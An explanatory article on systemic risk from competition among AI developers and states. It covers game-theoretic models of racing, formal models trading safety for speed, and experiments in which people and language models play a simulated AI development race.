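# Systemic Risk from Uncoordinated Competition among States, Firms and Blocs during a Technology Transition

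## What systemic risk from competition is, and the games that describe it

Systemic risk from competition is the danger that competitors create together while each pursues its own advantage. The competitors may be states, firms or blocs, which are groups of states joined by alliance, trade rules or a common supply of technology. The outcome can occur even if none of them wants it, and often none could have prevented it alone. Scholars of international relations developed the idea to explain arms races, and economists developed it to explain banking crises. The debate about artificial intelligence (AI) now draws on both.

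The European railways before 1914 are a much-discussed example. Each general staff planned to send its army to the frontier by train, on schedules so tightly interlocked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Each plan made sense for its own country, because an army that assembled late might lose the war in the opening weeks. The railways worked as intended, but the plans together gave every government in a crisis a reason to move before its neighbours did. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) acknowledges that historians still dispute how much this contributed to the First World War.

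*The Concept of Systemic Risk* (European Central Bank, 2009) found no commonly accepted definition of systemic risk in finance research. *Where the Risks Lie* (Benoît, Colliard and colleagues, 2015), a survey of 220 papers, uses a minimal definition, in which many market participants suffer severe losses at once and the losses then spread. Outside finance, the term can mean the risk that a whole system fails because its parts share a hazard or pass failures to one another.

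Common exposure means that the parts of a system share a hazard, whether or not they are linked. Banks that hold the same kind of mortgage can fail in the same week without ever having lent each other anything. Contagion spreads through links, as when one bank defaults, its lenders take the loss, and some of them default in turn. In a test given by Benoît and colleagues, contagion is present when Cov(π_i, π_j | ε_S = 0) > 0, where π_i and π_j are the payoffs of two banks and ε_S is a shock that hits everyone. This means the two payoffs still tend to move together when the common shock is zero. In practice the two mechanisms combine, because a bank in trouble sells assets, which pushes prices down and causes losses for every other holder of those assets.

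Banks partly choose their exposure. In some of the models that Benoît and colleagues survey, a government rescues banks only when many fail together, so each bank does best by taking the same bets as its rivals. AI could also create common exposure, since failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models and infrastructure (Sienicki and Sienicki, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). On contagion, Bharath Reddy worries in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (The Indian Express, 2026) that a government could blame an AI-enabled cyberattack on the wrong country and set off a crisis. The analogy with banking is limited because a bank supervisor can read many exposures off balance sheets, and AI has no equivalent record.

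A technology transition is the period in which a new technology is changing who holds power and wealth, before rules and safeguards have settled. Competition in such a period easily becomes a race, in which much of the reward depends on being first or ahead. A shared hazard is a danger that falls on all competitors, and on outsiders, whoever caused it. Much of the harm from such a hazard is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the actor.

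### Three games

Game theory has a simple account of how sensible choices add up to a bad result. Take two frontier developers, firms that build the most capable AI models of the day. Each can restrain itself, say by holding a model back until its safeguards are ready, or it can rush. In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with firm A's written first:

| | B restrains | B rushes |
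|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A rushes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rushing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm can do better by changing its own choice alone. It leaves each firm with 1, when joint restraint would have given each 3. A promise to restrain doesn't change these payoffs, but a penalty of more than 2 points for rushing would make restraint a firm's better choice whatever its rival does. Restraint in a prisoner's dilemma therefore needs enforcement, at least if the rivals meet only once.

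Rearranging the same four numbers gives two other games. The order of the payoffs below follows Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). The equilibria depend only on that order, while the probabilities in the next paragraphs depend on the exact numbers.

| Game | Rush alone | Both restrain | Both rush | Restrain alone | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both rush |
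| Assurance game (stag hunt) | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Both restrain, or both rush |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | One rushes and the other restrains |

The stag hunt comes from a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters who all stay at their posts trap a stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, he eats lightly, but the stag escapes and the others go hungry. In this game both firms like joint restraint best, and once they reach it neither has a reason to leave, but each has to trust the other to restrain. If a firm thinks its rival will restrain with probability p, restraint has the higher expected payoff when 5p > 3p + (1 − p), which means p above one third. The threshold rises with the harm from restraining alone. If a firm that restrains alone loses 10 points instead of getting 0, p has to exceed 11/13, about 85 per cent, so a firm that prefers joint restraint and thinks its rival will probably restrain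 may still rush. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, thought that this fear of exploitation did most to set states against each other.

In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and the one who swerves loses face. For two firms in this position, mutual rushing is now the worst outcome for both, and each wants the other to give way. If neither knows which of them will, each rushes with probability 2/3 in the symmetric equilibrium, and they collide with probability 4/9. If the payoff of a collision falls from 0 to −10, each rushes with probability only 2/13, and they collide about 2 per cent of the time. Fear of a collision restrains people, provided they see it coming. The danger comes from bluff and misjudgement, since each driver gains by seeming less frightened than the other.

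The payoffs in a real rivalry have to be estimated, and the estimate may be incomplete. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 in which W. G. Nicholson considered building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, both would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. Nicholson favoured building. Jervis notes that Nicholson never listed the case in which neither side built. Without it, we cannot tell whether Britain faced a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

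AI firms' conduct also leaves it unclear which game they are in. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revised its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Taken literally, that policy fits a stag hunt, because a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would relax its requirements whatever its competitors did. Firms have also shown some restraint without a deal. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026), OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, at what it called a competitive cost, and its rival Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Neither firm would do this in a strict one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But the pauses were short,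 and gains in security or reputation may offset part of the cost, so this restraint does not settle which game the firms are in.

Perhaps none of the three games fits. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Oye took this warning seriously and told analysts to look first for Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, so an agreement offers no joint gain. Deadlock may describe the United States and China. Chatham House, the London policy institute, judges that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements. If that is right, better treaty design would achieve little until the US government changed its estimate of the danger.

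### Many players, and nobody above them

Races often have more than two entrants, and restraint gets harder as the number of entrants grows. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose there are five firms, and each can give up 2 points to take a precaution that brings 1 point of safety to every firm. A firm that acts alone loses 1 point overall, but if all five act, each gains 3. Yet whatever the others do, each firm is 1 point better off if it skips the precaution. This is a collective action problem, a situation in which each actor's best choice leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. Olson allowed for exceptions. A member will act alone if it is so large that its own share of the benefit exceeds what it gives up. Small groups also manage better than large ones, which is mildly encouraging for an industry with a few leading firms.

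*What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research* (Fountain, 2026) describes the problem of slowing AI in these same terms. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, similarly says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories are reporting a pressure they feel, and their account fits a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma.

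States also face what John Herz in 1950 named the security dilemma. Steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis contrasts this with domestic life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever British ministers intended. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, saw it as a means of invasion. The dilemma can arise without an aggressor, although Jervis thought the British were partly right about the German fleet. It is more severe when weapons favour attack over defence.

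No government stands above states to settle such fears. Oye starts from the premise that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises, and Jervis adds that leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors. This creates a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it later.

Firms under one government are better placed than states to escape a prisoner's dilemma, because a legislature can set a penalty that makes cooperation the better choice and courts can collect it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore see regulators' lack of resources and competence as the main domestic obstacle. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is relying on this power to enforce cooperation when he asks Congress for binding rules. But the government that could impose them is itself in a race. Reddy writes in The Indian Express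 that competition keeps companies from slowing down and countries from imposing restraints. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal.

### Structural risk

Writers on AI safety have tended to divide dangers into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories identify only the last step in a causal chain. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises from the way a technology and the environment in which people compete shape each other. By their test, a risk is structural if it would stay about the same with a more careful engineer or a user without malice.

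Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

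The crash was also an accident, so these categories overlap. Most disasters probably mix incompetence, malice and bad incentives. The structural category is still useful because it suggests different remedies. Better engineers might have helped Uber, but a rule against disabling emergency brakes on public roads would have relieved the same pressure on every firm in the industry.

In late 2026, four contests create such pressure around AI. States compete for military systems, with the United States and China far ahead of the rest. Firms compete for attention, meaning users' time and habits. The leading American firms include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek. The same firms compete for capital. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion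 when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The United States and China also compete for allies, the United States partly through Pax Silica, a coalition that Chatham House describes as resting more on supply chains and economic advantage than on shared values.

### When competition stops serving the public

Competition usually benefits the public because rivals cut prices and improve products, and incumbents who ask for limits on their own industry deserve suspicion. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture". According to Axios, he argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and startups can't. That objection matters even if AI is dangerous, because a justified rule can still entrench the firms that lobbied for it.

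Competition might even favour safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which firms compete on safety too. His later essay supports this with an anecdote of his own. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies soon take more interest in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and so draws its rivals into that race.

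The general case for competition assumes that whoever takes a risk mostly bears it, through lost customers or lost money. That assumption fails when the hazard is shared. Suppose that each act of rushing in the prisoner's dilemma also harms everyone, including bystanders, by h points. Rushing now yields 5 − h against a rival that restrains itself, while restraint yields 3. Rushing yields 1 − 2h against a rival that rushes, while restraint yields −h. If h is 0.9, rushing is still better in both cases, so both firms rush. Each firm ends at −0.8, and each bystander loses 1.8. If h is between 1 and 2, the game becomes chicken. If h is above 2, each firm does better by restraining itself, whatever its rival does.

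This gives defenders of open competition a decent reply, because competitors who expect to suffer the harm themselves have a reason to hold back without a regulator. A large prize for being first greatly weakens that reply. If the payoff of rushing alone rises from 5 to 50, a firm facing a restrained rival will rush unless h exceeds 47. Chatham House describes artificial general intelligence, or superintelligence, as a prize of this kind, one that promises the winner a national advantage that rivals could not match. Doubt about the hazard has a similar effect, because firms and governments act on the harm they expect, and one that thinks the hazard unlikely will behave as if h were small. Where a shared hazard and a large prize for being first occur together, competition can no longer be presumed to serve the public, and anyone who thinks a particular race will do so has to make the case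 for that race.

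## Why rivals trade safety for speed: the formal models

The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken give each rival only two choices. Real developers decide how fast to go and how much care to take, so economists and political scientists have built models in which speed and safety vary by degrees. Researchers can use these models to work out how the danger changes when the prize grows, another rival enters, or rivals learn more about each other.

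Here is an example constructed for this text, with invented numbers. Each of n rivals chooses a speed x_i, and X is the sum of all the speeds. A rival wins a prize worth V with probability x_i/X, its share of the total. Choose the units of speed so that the chance of a disaster equals X, and suppose that a disaster costs every rival L. The expected payoff of rival i is then

V·x_i/X − L·X

A little more speed raises the rival's expected prize at the rate V(X − x_i)/X² and its expected loss at the rate L. It speeds up until the two rates are equal. In equilibrium all the rivals choose the same speed, so x_i = X/n, and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(nX) = L. The chance of disaster is therefore

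X = (V/L) × (n − 1)/n

With V = 1 and L = 10, the chance of disaster is 5 per cent for two rivals and 8 per cent for five. Each of the five expects to gain 0.2 from the prize and lose 0.8 from disaster, for a net −0.6. If all five slowed almost to a halt, each would still have a one in five chance of winning, at almost no risk. But if one rival stopped and the other four held their speed, it would give up its 0.2 and cut the chance of disaster only to 6.4 per cent, so its expected loss would be 0.64 rather than 0.6. The other four would then do better by going a little faster, so the chance of disaster would settle at 7.5 per cent and the rival that stopped would expect to lose 0.75.

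Rivals slow down when a disaster would be worse, but they end up no better off. If L doubles from 10 to 20, the chance of disaster halves to 4 per cent, so each rival still expects to lose 0.8 from it. Part of the problem is an externality, since each rival ignores the losses of the other four. With L at 10, making each rival count the losses of all five would cut the chance of disaster from 8 to 1.6 per cent. The remaining 1.6 per cent comes from the contest itself, in which a rival can improve its odds only by worsening another's.

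### What rivals know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model rivals with different abilities. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. The AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

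Risk falls with higher μ and rises with greater enmity. More surprisingly, it can also rise when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows anyone's capability, a 33 per cent chance of disaster if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public.

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has little reason to cut safety. A slight cut raises its chance of winning a little, but it also adds risk in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, so at these values it is not worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak does cut safety, and at these values a team with capability 1 sets its safety at one half. The winner is then dangerous only if it is weak, which happens only when both teams are weak.

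When capabilities are public, the danger comes from a close race. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The laggard can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it concedes, it expects (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. It therefore concedes as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses that maximum. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster to stay ahead. Public knowledge does more harm than private knowledge, at least when μ is large, because two teams are close more often than every team is weak, which is the dangerous case when capabilities are private. Private knowledge does more harm when enmity and μ are both low. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, two teams run a 56 per cent risk of disaster with private information and a 42 per cent risk with public information.

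Adding teams raises the risk in most cases. But when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

The finding about public information depends on the slightest lead deciding the race. In Emery, Park and Trager (2022), *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the authors called this an extreme assumption, along with the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Their later version, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keeps the same trade-off and similar payoffs for two states but lets luck matter. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, it wins with probability

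exp(m·k_i) / [exp(m·k_i) + exp(m·k_j)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 in k gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6, and over 99 per cent when m is 50.

Greater decisiveness usually increases the danger, because cutting corners then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main calculation, which assumes high enmity, public information is the more dangerous kind only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6. Below that, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, and a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to gamble. When the loser's tests also contribute to the hazard, risk rises whatever the states know, partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care. If one state minds disaster less than its rival, the rival becomes less careful too.

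The paper illustrates the effect of information with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close race, and President Eisenhower hurried a satellite programme that he had been content to let proceed slowly. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and provoked no race with its rivals. The cases fit the model, but with only one for each combination of gap and information, they do not test it. The missile case is also an awkward example of missing information, since Khrushchev was boasting in public about missiles he did not have.

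Their evidence on decisiveness comes from the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily and keeping secrets. The model predicts this change, though the United States had also entered the war by then.

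### Waiting until the technology is better understood

The teams in these models decide once. A real government can wait until it understands a technology better, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives two states that choice. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of rising a level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The weaker version is less likely to cause a disaster but also less likely to win. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. A state at the top level has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster, which gives states a reason to wait.

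In this model, a close race can be safer than an uneven one, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found for public information. A laggard with no real chance gives up, but one that has a decent chance and dreads losing deploys its technology before understanding it, because waiting probably means defeat. The leader may then deploy early as well, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the risk falls. The result reverses when enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor. The laggard then waits, and the danger rises if it catches up.

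Stafford and colleagues also found that a safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In a calculation with e = 0.3, both states always deploy their most capable version if the chance of disaster from each such deployment is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, an equilibrium exists in which the laggard holds back, and above 20 per cent, one exists in which both do. Cutting the risk per deployment from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to deploy their most capable versions and raise the overall risk, though a much larger cut would lower it. Safety work is less likely to backfire between bitter enemies, because they are already willing to deploy their most dangerous versions. These comparisons use the safest equilibrium available, so real states could do worse.

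Firms can also learn from each other's launches. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms each decide whether to launch an AI product now or later. The product may be unsafe, in which case it harms society and the firm pays for only part of the harm. A launch reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. The two products are likely to share faults because they use similar technology. A firm that waits can run a beta test, which is less conclusive than a launch. The firm that launches first wins a larger share of the market.

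Suppose first that beta tests are perfect. Launching early then teaches nobody anything, and in the case studied it loses money in the short run, so two firms maximising their joint profit would both wait. Competing firms may both launch anyway, to avoid losing the market. This is more likely the more similar their products are, because a firm gains most from its head start when its rival's product is also safe.

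If beta tests reveal little and the products are so alike that one launch shows whether both are safe, each firm would prefer its rival to launch first. Launches can then come later, or from fewer firms, than would be best for the two firms jointly. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from launching too early to waiting too long, and eventually neither would launch even under a joint plan. In some cases, as in a stag hunt, there is one equilibrium in which both firms wait and another in which both launch, and a firm launches only because it expects the other to.

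The argument about waiting too long applies to harms that a company can stop by withdrawing the product, such as those from a faulty driverless car. It is much weaker for an irreversible catastrophe, because the rival would learn from it too late to act.

Choi and colleagues also find that a monopolist has the right incentive when the share of the harm it is liable for matches the share of the benefit it keeps. If it keeps a quarter of the value its product creates, it should pay for a quarter of the damage. But rivals may still launch too early under that rule, because liability does not remove the reward for being first.

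### More rivals and larger prizes

New entrants, which competition authorities normally welcome, can do harm in a race with a shared hazard, even if the industry as a whole has no more money or computers than before. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. In the model, when more firms split the same pool of resources, more goes to speed and the risk of doom rises.

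Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race to reach AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The constructed example has a similar turning point, since two rivals break even but three or more each expect a loss.

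Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. In a crowded industry, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Where there are few firms, they can make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work while also moving faster. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry.

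Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies such a race. Each of N laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to spend on research into more capable AI. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. Each laboratory also has its own stake that does not depend on winning. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the prize and all the stakes.

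Delay helps because safety knowledge builds up with time. Gan calls the hazard that one extra month removes the value of a month. A common rule for the whole industry would keep slowing research as long as that value exceeded r, the monthly rate at which the laboratories discount future gains. A laboratory that chooses for itself demands a value of at least

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

The first term is N times larger than r because the laboratory counts only one Nth of the hazard that its speed adds. The second term reflects the incentive to win the contest, where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories, r at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.25 per cent a month under the common rule and about 8.3 per cent for a racing laboratory. The contest accounts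 for 7.5 percentage points of the racing laboratory's hurdle. A year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by only 2.5, so the contest in this example is some way from winner-take-all.

| Case in Gan's model | Research share of computing power (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
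| Two racing | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Four or five racing | 95 (the maximum) | 14.6 | 81 |
| Three racing, prize share of 25% | 8 | 29.4 | 49 |
| Three racing, prize share of 75% | 95 (the maximum) | 14.6 | 81 |

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for laboratories to race this hard, not whether they do. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule cuts it to 3.8 per cent. If the starting chance is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes laboratories spend half their computing power on research.

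The two causes multiply each other, so the percentage attributed to each also depends on which is removed first. If each laboratory still counts only its own share of the hazard, removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If each laboratory already counts the full hazard from its own research, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 per cent. These two figures average 65 per cent, and the corresponding average in the lower-risk case is 44 per cent.

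More safety research reduces the risk less than one might hope. If every laboratory raises its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent, because each also raises its research share from 50 to 75 per cent. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits, will not slow the race.

Some changes to the assumptions reverse the results. If safety knowledge did not accumulate, a slower takeoff would only lengthen the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow research. If open source meant that every laboratory published each capability finding immediately, nobody could get ahead, and research would slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too. If each new laboratory brings its own fixed danger,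 laboratories may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories.

The models differ on how rivals respond when one firm slows down. In the constructed example, they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they slow down too, provided the first firm's commitment is credible. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the stake that each laboratory keeps anyway, and by speeding up if the prize is comparatively small. In his main case, a large slowdown makes rivals slow down. If one of three laboratories drops to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would bring if it bound all three.

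### The assumptions behind the results

In all these models, the reward for a lead pushes rivals toward speed, whether that reward takes the form of enmity, decisiveness, market share or a prize. How long a lead lasts in practice therefore matters a great deal. The race weakens when customers can easily switch to a later, better model. Choi and colleagues expect switching to get harder as AI agents learn their users' habits, and note that a laboratory with better models can use them to build the next generation faster.

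A prize is enough to produce a dangerous race, even without a shared hazard. If each rival's speed in the constructed example endangered only itself, its own extra speed would harm it just as much as before, so it would choose the same speed. Stafford and colleagues likewise found that their main results survive when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. But without a shared hazard, a rival could escape the danger by stopping, and would lose nothing. With one, rivals that leave the race remain exposed, as do those who never joined it.

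Fear of disaster can still restrain rivals, as in the game of chicken. According to Gan's summary of a model by Fudenberg and Koh, high risk rules out perpetual racing. *AI races*, an unpublished paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, goes further. According to its machine-written abstract, companies are unlikely to end up at very low levels of safety because other options are better for all of them, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or enforcing an agreement to publish safety research. Those options would be better for everyone, but the commitment problem remains, because they work only if a company that loses the draw stays out and one that signs the agreement keeps publishing.

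The assumption that most favours a race to the bottom is that care only slows a developer down. None of these models lets a firm win customers by being visibly more careful than its rivals. If customers in the constructed example took 0.1 of sales away from a firm for every percentage point of risk it added, the chance of disaster with five rivals would fall from 8 to 4 per cent. If buyers rewarded caution more than an early launch, firms would compete to be careful, and an additional rival could make the industry safer. For this to happen, buyers would have to be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one before anything went wrong.

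## What experiments and developers' conduct show about racing

The formal models assume that rivals weigh their payoffs and act on them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how pairs of people behaved when they played two companies competing to develop a technology.

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. They also earned points: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the player who chose Unsafe and 0.6 for the other. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a one in five chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Winners and players who tied then risked a setback that would wipe out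 everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 when it is 60 and 7 when it is 90. Both players therefore do far better by always choosing Safe at the two higher levels, while at 10 per cent they do slightly better by always choosing Unsafe, which makes the game a mild case of Deadlock. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize, and even at 90 per cent that choice is worth about 99 points. The slightest lead decides this race, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, so the temptation to choose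 Unsafe at least once is strong at every level of risk.

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the hypotheses that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's taste for risk, measured with a choice of lotteries, would affect how they played. The data supported neither. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64 per cent of the time, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

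The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of what preceded each choice. The rival's last move was the best predictor. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. Position in the race mattered less. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a full step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent.

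That second estimate is fragile. Its p-value is 0.048 in a regression that includes the player's first move and 0.113 in one that leaves it out. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate changes sign, so if anything the leaders were more likely to keep taking risks. In the regression that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the estimate for the rival's last move is less than half as large, and neither it nor race position reaches the usual 5 per cent threshold. The paper's title therefore rests on the weaker of two exploratory results. The stronger one is consistent with repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, in which people also tend to copy the other player's last move.

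The experiment had no comparison group developing the same technology without a rival, so it can't show that competition made people less careful. The game also had no shared hazard, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

Firms also differ from these players in their stakes, procedures and information. The players competed for £2 in a session of about 20 minutes, while a laboratory's decision passes through engineers, lawyers and a board, with billions of dollars at stake. Each player saw the rival's last move, accumulated risk and progress on the screen, but a laboratory rarely knows so much about its competitors' safety work. The size of the effects is therefore a poor guide to how firms would behave. The lottery result probably applies to firms best. Players' taste for risk barely predicted who chose Unsafe, so risky development does not require unusually reckless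 developers.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves and compared the first five rounds with those of the human players.

| Player | Unsafe choices (%) | What best predicted the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 | Gap between the players |
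| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 | Nothing stood out |
| People | 56 | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 | Level of risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83 | Level of risk |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. An average close to the human one can be misleading, because people varied much more than any single model did. The researchers sorted the games into eleven recurring patterns. People's games included all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of only two.

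Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest level of risk and almost never at the highest. An evolutionary model of the game, in which successful strategies spread, predicts that Unsafe play falls from 99 per cent at the lowest level to 2 per cent at the highest. Opus 5's choices were closer to this prediction than people's were.

The wording of the instructions could affect the models' choices more than the game did. Describing a model's company as led by a very risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised the model's share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the seven main models followed the race, because the researchers did not give them the comprehension test they gave a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race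 correctly only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs 17 per cent.

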